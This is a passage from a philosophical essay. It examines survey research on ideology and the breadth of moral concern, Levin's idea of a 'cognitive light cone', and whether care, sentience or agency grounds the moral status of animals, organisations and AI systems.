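| Love of all others | 3,360 | −0.20 |
| Nationalism | 13,030 | 0.46 |
| Universalism | 13,160 | −0.41 |
| Identification with one's country | 14,180 | 0.28 |
| Identification with all humanity | 14,180 | −0.34 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. Ideology shares about 17 per cent of the variation in universalism, but less than half of 1 per cent of the variation in love of family, an effect Waytz and colleagues call exceedingly small. They also showed groups of moving shapes to about 4,400 people. Some groups stayed close together and others drifted apart. Conservatives tended to prefer the tighter groups (a correlation of 0.20), so the ideological difference is not only about policies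 such as immigration.

Another part of the study produced a pair of heat maps that later spread widely online. Big Think explains that participants clicked on the ring that their moral circle extended to, so the maps show how far people's concern reaches rather than where it is strongest. The conservatives' map is brightest near the centre and the liberals' near the edge. Many people took this to mean that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families, but someone who clicks on "all mammals" has included their family too.

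### Whether wider concern is thinner concern

People who extend concern to more beings could care less about those closest to them. The total score on the Moral Expansiveness Scale cannot show whether they do, because different distributions of concern can produce the same total. Someone who puts ten entities in the inner circle and excludes the other 20 scores 30, and so does someone who puts all 30 on the fringes.

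*Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (Law, Bae and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at the ratings separately. It used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four earlier online samples totalling 3,201 people, and a new group of 899. The team included Liane Young, who had worked on the 2019 study. According to Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, people in the representative sample who rated human outsiders highly also tended to rate their relatives highly. In the online samples and the new group, liberals and conservatives alike put family and friends first. Liberals showed more concern for distant beings, but ideology often explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation.

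In these ratings, a person can give three points to a sister without taking any from a stranger. The researchers also asked the 899 people to divide 100 points among all the categories. Liberals then gave more to plants and future generations than conservatives did, although they still put those close to them first. Only with this fixed total did they give slightly less to family and friends than conservatives did.

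The fixed supply of points is the better guide to a cognitive light cone, because Levin defines goals by what an agent spends energy on, and an hour spent helping strangers can't also be spent helping a sister. But the points were imaginary, and Singer (1997) notes in *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* that people can acknowledge what they ought to do without doing it. A record of how people divide their time and money would be closer to what Levin means by care.

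### People who do not exist yet

A moral circle can include beings who are distant in time as well as in space. Singer's argument seems to apply to both, since being born in 2150 is no better a reason for counting less than being born in another country. But future people are easy to leave out, because they cannot return a favour or demand a justification from anyone alive today, as the tribe demanded one from the woman with the nuts.

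Concern for other beings can also reach far into the future but be very weak. Suppose a government plans a century ahead but discounts future deaths by 3 per cent a year. Dividing by 1.03 for each year gives a death a century from now about a nineteenth of the weight of a death today, so the government would let 18 people die then to save one now. Another government plans only ten years ahead but counts every death in that period equally. The first government has the taller cone, but the second has more concern for the people it considers.

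Uncertainty is a good reason to give a distant forecast less weight. If a dam has only a 50 per cent chance of still standing in 2150, planners should count half the deaths its collapse would cause then. This adjustment reflects how likely the harm is and doesn't make it matter less if it happens.

### Circles that narrow

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Narrowing Circle* (2012) that the story of an expanding circle omits everything that has dropped out of it, and counting only the additions will always show expansion. Gods, spirits, ancestors and sacred places once received enormous care, and many people now give them none.

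One reply is that people who stop making offerings to a river spirit have changed their minds about what exists, not about who matters. That is reasonable, but a changed belief also explains some expansions of concern, as when someone starts to care about fish after learning that they probably feel pain. And beliefs about what exists do not explain every case. Some societies take far less trouble over the wishes of the dead than their ancestors did, though nobody doubts that the dead once lived and had wishes.

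People can also express concern for more beings while the treatment of those beings gets worse. Many who would say in a survey that chickens matter buy their meat from factory farms, and Levin calls the conditions for animals there "abhorrent".

Moral circles may also narrow as a child grows up. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in five countries that asked children aged five to ten whether a bystander had to help a child who had fallen or was hungry. The younger children in every country generally said yes, whether the bystander was a parent, a friend or a stranger. In Germany and the United States, older children thought that only parents had to help. In India and Japan, older children generally kept the wider view, and in Uganda it grew stronger with age.

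Ten-year-olds can plan much further ahead than five-year-olds, so as children in Germany and the United States got older, their cones presumably grew while they came to think that fewer people had a duty to help. This is only limited evidence against any simple link between a larger cone and wider concern, because a child may believe that strangers matter without believing that everyone has a duty to help them. Marshall and colleagues also point out that children give more of their stickers to strangers as they get older, so children can become more generous even as they come to think that people owe strangers less.

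### Reach, numbers and benefit

"Care" can refer to how far an agent's goals reach, how many beings they take into account, or whether they are for those beings' good. Some ordinary goals show how easily these come apart:

| Goal | Reach | Beings taken into account | For their good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse keeps a patient comfortable overnight | One bed, one night | One | Yes |
| A farmer improves the lives of the hens in a shed | One shed, about a year | 20,000 | Yes |
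| A pharaoh builds a tomb to last for ever | One site, thousands of years | Mainly the pharaoh | Yes |
| A government destroys swarms of locusts | Hundreds of kilometres, several years | Billions of locusts, and the farmers | Only for the farmers |
| Health workers eradicate smallpox | The whole planet, permanently | Everyone | Yes |

The size of an agent's cone does not determine how many beings the agent cares about. The farmer who begins to count the hens' suffering considers 20,000 more beings, though none of the farmer's goals reaches any farther in space. Singer's step from human beings to other animals often has the same effect, because many of the animals live nearby. A large cone can also involve little concern for others. The locust programme has to track billions of creatures in order to kill them, and the pharaoh's goal extends thousands of years into the future but benefits hardly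 anyone.

Levin's claim is true if it means only that a larger cone makes more compassion possible. Nobody can work for the good of people in 2200 without a goal that reaches 2200. But an agent with that reach could also work against those people, or build a lasting monument without considering them at all. The separate "radius of care" in Pezzulo and Levin's list of dimensions handles this better, but we would also need to record whether the agent means well toward the beings inside that radius.

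Reach and concern might still tend to go together in practice. The surveys cannot settle this, because they measured whom people care about and not how far their goals extend. Researchers could ask people which projects they spend time and money on, how far away and how far ahead each project reaches, and who is supposed to benefit. If reach encourages concern, people with longer-range projects should be trying to benefit more beings than people of similar age, income and education with shorter-range projects. A property developer with a 30-year plan to get rich would count against the link, and so would a volunteer who looks after every stray cat on one street but plans no more than a week ahead.

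## What a being's cone says about what it is owed

Doctor and colleagues discuss beings that engineers have only begun to build, such as robots run by living brain tissue. They propose that people's duties towards such a being should depend on how much care, or concern to relieve stress, it can show to those around it, either now or as a "latent potential". This links two separate matters, how widely a being cares for others and its moral status. A being has moral status if it deserves consideration for its own sake. A child has moral status but a car doesn't, although someone who scratches the car may wrong its owner.

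### The spouse with an artificial kidney

Doctor and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a spouse who receives an engineered kidney. Presumably this changes nothing about what the partners owe each other. Surgeons then replace several more organs, part of the brain and finally all of it with devices that do the same jobs. It is hard to say which operation turned a person with spare parts into a robot that only simulates affection. Doctor and colleagues conclude that neither a being's material nor its origin can settle what others owe it. They also reject scores on particular tasks, such as IQ tests, because machine learning has progressed, and suggest care as the criterion instead.

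The proposal is most attractive for hybrids. Committees that oversee animal research protect vertebrates, but a wheeled robot steered by rat neurons is not clearly a vertebrate, and no list of species will include everything engineers could build. Levin's 2026 paper *Ingressing Minds* anticipates an "immense diversity of morally important beings".

Other philosophers agree that what a being is made of should not decide what it is owed. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an artificial being with no morally relevant difference from a human would deserve similar consideration. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Jeff Sebo makes a similar case with a story about two imaginary roommates. As WellBeing International retells it, both look and behave like ordinary people, but one is a Neanderthal and the other is a robot with a silicon brain.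 Someone who learned this after years of living with them would probably not conclude that they had never mattered.

But the replacement example does not show that care is what matters, because the spouse may also keep everything else, including memories and the ability to feel pain. A woman with advanced dementia stops making plans, then stops recognising her husband, and in the end cares about little beyond the warmth of her blanket. Her capacity for care has permanently shrunk, but few people would say that her husband owes her less comfort. And if a device preserved a spouse's kind behaviour but ended all experience, some people would think that the spouse had died.

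The proposal works better as an account of relationships than of duties. Doctor and colleagues want to gauge both "what kind of relationship we can have" with a being and what duties we have towards it. A being that can care about others, unlike a newt, can be a friend or a colleague. But people can owe something to a being they could never befriend.

Origin also matters, because who made a being can affect who owes it help, even if it doesn't affect whether the being deserves any. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024), Olaf Witkowski (a co-author of the 2022 proposal) and Eric Schwitzgebel suggest that makers may have special obligations to their creations, as parents have to children, because they bring into existence beings that never agreed to be vulnerable and dependent.

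### Feeling as the boundary

The main rival view is that what a being is owed depends on whether it is sentient. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that we should ask whether other creatures can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Singer, quoted in *Boundaries of Consideration* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023), calls sentience "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others". On this view, a hen with a broken wing has a claim to help because the wing hurts, however small her goals are.

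Sebo's book and Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) discuss what to do when nobody knows whether a being can feel. Birch begins with Kate Bainbridge, who was intubated for months without sedation because her doctors wrongly assumed she was not conscious (recounted in Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, 2025). Looking for signs that she had goals would have been no safer, since someone who cannot move or speak may show none.

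Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility and is good enough to identify what might harm the being. His candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, most crabs and their relatives, and adult insects. He lists spiders and insect larvae only as priorities for research. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (2024), Sebo explains that Birch wants randomly selected groups of citizens to recommend precautions in proportion to the risk. Sebo himself thinks a being deserves some consideration if there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that it matters.

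The evidence for sentience is different from the evidence for a large cone. Hermit crabs, for example, weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon. Birch treats this weighing of risks and opportunities as a sign that an animal may be sentient, even though the crab's decision concerns a single shell and is over quickly. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against a better position, presumably without feeling anything. Whoever is right, the crab's behaviour would not be better evidence of pain if its goals reached further.

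The sentience view can also have startling consequences. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of a person's capacity for pleasure and pain, their total capacity equals that of 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the human population. If concern should be proportional to this capacity and add up across individuals, we may have to put insects ahead of people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether to accept this conclusion or reject the principles that lead to it. The second principle, that concern adds up, is easier to abandon, because one can believe that every insect matters without believing that enough of them outweigh a child.

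### Newborns, dogs and a vaccination programme

A newborn wants milk, warmth and an end to discomfort, and these goals reach only a few minutes ahead. If duties depended only on the care a being can show now, people would owe a newborn less than an adult dog. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel point out that people ordinarily give infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities full moral status, so anyone who proposes a test based on cognitive ability has to explain why.

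Doctor and colleagues can answer that a newborn has the potential to care about a great deal, but that is a strange reason to relieve its pain. As late as the 1980s, surgeons on both sides of the Atlantic apparently often operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic. This was terrible because of the pain the babies felt at the time, and it would have been just as terrible for a baby with only a week to live. Counting potential also includes too much, since a fertilised egg has much the same potential as a newborn, and a blank computer might one day run a program that cares about millions of people. A defender of the proposal would need to say how close a potential must be to being realised before it counts.

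A dog with a broken leg has no such potential. Doctor and colleagues could reply that a dog cares about some things, so people owe it something. They write of "proportional moral relationships" but give no formula. Levin has put a dog's concerns within about 100 yards, while human goals can cover the planet, whose radius is about 70,000 times as large. If duties rose in direct proportion to a cone's radius, one minute of a person's pain would have the dreadful result of counting as much as 70,000 minutes, or about seven weeks, of equal pain in a dog.

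Under the same formula, a change of outlook would entitle a person to vastly more. Someone who takes the Bodhisattva vow acquires an infinite Care cone, according to Doctor and colleagues, so the formula would entitle that person to infinitely more than anyone who hasn't taken it. In his 2019 paper, Levin suggests that a person who fully let go of memory, anticipation and striving, which he takes to be the aim of Zen, would dissolve the self. That person's cone would vanish. Yet if both people broke a leg, the difference in their cones would give a doctor no reason to treat one before the other.

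Organisations raise the opposite problem, because they may have vast goals and feel nothing. A tobacco company might score poorly on a test of care towards others, but the World Health Organization's smallpox programme would score very well, because it worked for the good of everyone on Earth and all future generations. The organisation wound the programme down after it had eradicated the disease. Closing it would have wronged the staff if they had been left without their pensions, but nobody thinks that it wronged the programme itself.

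List and Pettit argue that some groups literally have aims, but they still think a group's rights should depend on whether those rights serve individual people. The smallpox programme is harder to exclude under Levin's framework, in which groups can be selves whether or not they have feelings. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note that some researchers think a country such as the United States might be literally conscious. If that were true, winding up a large organisation could be a serious matter. The reason would be its experiences, though, so a small organisation that suffered would have the same claim.

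### What a pancreas might feel

Levin's 2019 paper makes almost no claims about consciousness. He writes that his examples concern abilities an outside observer can study, and that nothing in the model explains why any of them should come with experience. The exception is a short closing section, "What Does It Feel Like to be a Pancreas?", where he reasons that some nervous systems produce experience and other networks of cells differ little from them except in speed, so it is natural to suppose that being an organ may feel like something too. He thinks a pancreas may have as much "proto-consciousness" as a simple network of neurons, though he does not credit it with self-awareness like a human's.

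This argument depends on the claim that the differences are minor. Nobody knows which features of a nervous system produce experience, so nobody can be sure that a pancreas has them. Birch excludes insect larvae from his list of candidates partly because one region of their brains is not fully developed, a much smaller difference than the one between a brain and a pancreas. He also considers the idea that all living things are sentient too speculative to guide policy.

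Without a theory of consciousness, the cone supports conclusions about moral status only with a further premise. That premise could be that having goals is enough for moral status, even without feeling, or that larger goals are evidence of richer feeling. Levin argues for neither in his paper. The second is doubtful because a program that controls a city's traffic has a larger goal than a hen does, but the hen is much more likely to suffer.

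If Levin is right about the pancreas, it is also unclear how many beings in one body are owed moral consideration. In his account, a person, their organs and their cells are all selves. If each also has moral status, a surgeon who removes a tumour must weigh the patient's interests against those of many millions of cancer cells. Perhaps a cell's feelings are too faint to matter, or a body has only one subject of experience, but measuring the cells' goals would not show which is true.

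Levin says that his model can perhaps be seen as a form of panpsychism, which in its strongest version holds that everything is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if this version is true and some things lack moral status, then consciousness alone isn't enough for moral status. A panpsychist who wants to treat a child differently from a pebble must appeal to something else, such as pain or the ability to have goals.

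### Status from agency

Some philosophers think that agency, the capacity to form and pursue goals, contributes to moral status. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that animals count morally, but less than people do, because people have more developed mental capacities, including the ability to make long-term plans. If a mouse had a tenth of a person's status, for example, ten minutes of its pain would count as much as one minute of equally bad pain in a person.

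One of Kagan's arguments that mice count for less than people is based on fairness. Many people think the worse off should have priority. Even a lucky mouse has a short life with few of the good things in a human one, so if mice counted equally, people might have to spend most of what they have on mice. But one could instead compare each animal's life with a good life for its own kind, and by that standard many mice are doing well.

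Giving more weight to beings with greater capacities would also rank some people above others, such as an engineer who plans for the next ice age above a neighbour who lives from day to day. Kagan would avoid this by using only a few broad levels of status in practice, with ordinary people all on the same one. Future machines might still reach a higher level. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously self-serving" to hold that humans are just above the threshold that gives them priority over animals and that no higher threshold exists. Levin doubts that the human cone is the largest possible, so if status depends on the size of the cone, humans could lose their place at the top.

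A being's long-term plans affect what can harm it more clearly than they affect how much its harm counts. Cancelling an event planned for next year does nothing to a hen, but keeping her in a cage today may make her miserable. A person can suffer from the cage too, and can also lose twenty years of work in a fire. Singer has long thought that killing a being with hopes for its future is worse for this reason, although he gives equal weight to equal pains. Knowing a being's goals could therefore help people treat it well, even if the size of those goals doesn't affect its moral status.

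Another view is that agency is enough for moral status, even without feeling. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report by Robert Long, Sebo, Birch and others, considers this view alongside the more familiar argument from consciousness. An AI system might have "robust agency" if it sets and pursues goals based on its own beliefs and desires. The report acknowledges that the argument from agency is more controversial, because many philosophers think moral status requires consciousness.

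A speaker interviewed by Sentientism objects that when an agent without consciousness fails to reach its goal, it's hard to imagine "that it really matters to that being". The philosopher Nicolas Delon disagrees, arguing in *Agential value* that things can go well or badly for a being that isn't sentient. This is easy to accept in a weak sense, since sunlight is good for a plant and a leaking radiator is bad for an engine. It is harder to explain why an unfeeling agent's failure gives anyone a reason to help it for its own sake, when an engine's leaking radiator does not.

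Witkowski and Schwitzgebel discuss the philosopher David Chalmers's case of Spock, named after the *Star Trek* character, who reasons and perceives consciously but never feels pleasure or pain. Destroying his life's work for fun still seems wrong. This seems to support the agency view, but since Spock is conscious, it shows at most that status doesn't require pleasure or pain. Birch accepts something like this, holding that to have status, a being must be conscious and must also consciously register whether its interests are being served, either through feelings or by consciously endorsing its goals. A Spock with no experience at all would be a better test of agency alone, but intuitions about that case are much less clear.

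Even if agency is enough for a being to be owed something, having large goals may not be. A thermostat has a goal in the control engineer's sense, so a sensible view based on agency has to require something more, such as beliefs, desires or the ability to revise a goal. An agent can meet these requirements with only small goals. One that thought carefully about a small garden would meet them better than a simple controller for a national power grid.

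### What others can expect of a being

Doctor and colleagues ask what moral responsibility unfamiliar beings have and what obligations people have towards them. The cone is more useful for the first question. Sebo separates the two in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He says that welfare interests generate rights, and that rational and moral agency generates duties. A being can have either without the other, but he says AI systems might have both.

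Suppose someone leaves a tap running and the bath overflows, ruining the flat below. People would blame an adult for this but not a two-year-old, whose goals don't yet extend to the neighbour's flat. The adult could have considered the neighbour, even if they were thinking only of the bath. The cone fits this way of assigning blame because it shows the largest goals an agent *can* pursue.

| | What others may owe it for its own sake | What others can expect of it |
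|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Food, warmth and relief from pain | Nothing |
| Hen | Relief from pain and room to move | Nothing |
| Adult human being | All of these, and respect for long-term plans | To avoid foreseeable harm, even to people not yet born |
| Vaccination programme | Nothing, if it feels nothing and agency alone is not enough | To keep its promises and watch for side effects |
| Traffic-control program | Nothing, on the same conditions | To work as designed, while its makers answer for its mistakes |

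The last row shows that large goals are not enough for responsibility. The traffic program has a city-wide goal, but it cannot understand a complaint from residents kept awake by the noise. Responsibility also requires knowing what one's actions are likely to do and being able to act otherwise and respond to moral reasons. Researchers would have to test for these abilities separately. The cone sets a rough outer limit on what an agent can be responsible for, because it makes little sense to blame an agent for neglecting something it could never have made a goal.

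The relevant cone is often that of the being who has the duty, not the being who benefits. A fox that kills a hen does nothing wrong, but a farmer who keeps 20,000 hens in pain may do a great wrong, because the farmer has abilities the fox lacks. We can expect people, but not dogs, to consider climate, extinction and the lives of their great-grandchildren, because people can plan on that scale and dogs can't.

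This distinction also affects what engineers should build. Doctor and colleagues advise building only compassionate beings, which makes sense given what people will need to expect from them. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, warn against the temptation to build AI with human-level moral standing that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators. Such a machine would show great care for others and might never ask for anything. If it could suffer, its makers would still owe it protection, including from their own willingness to let it sacrifice itself.
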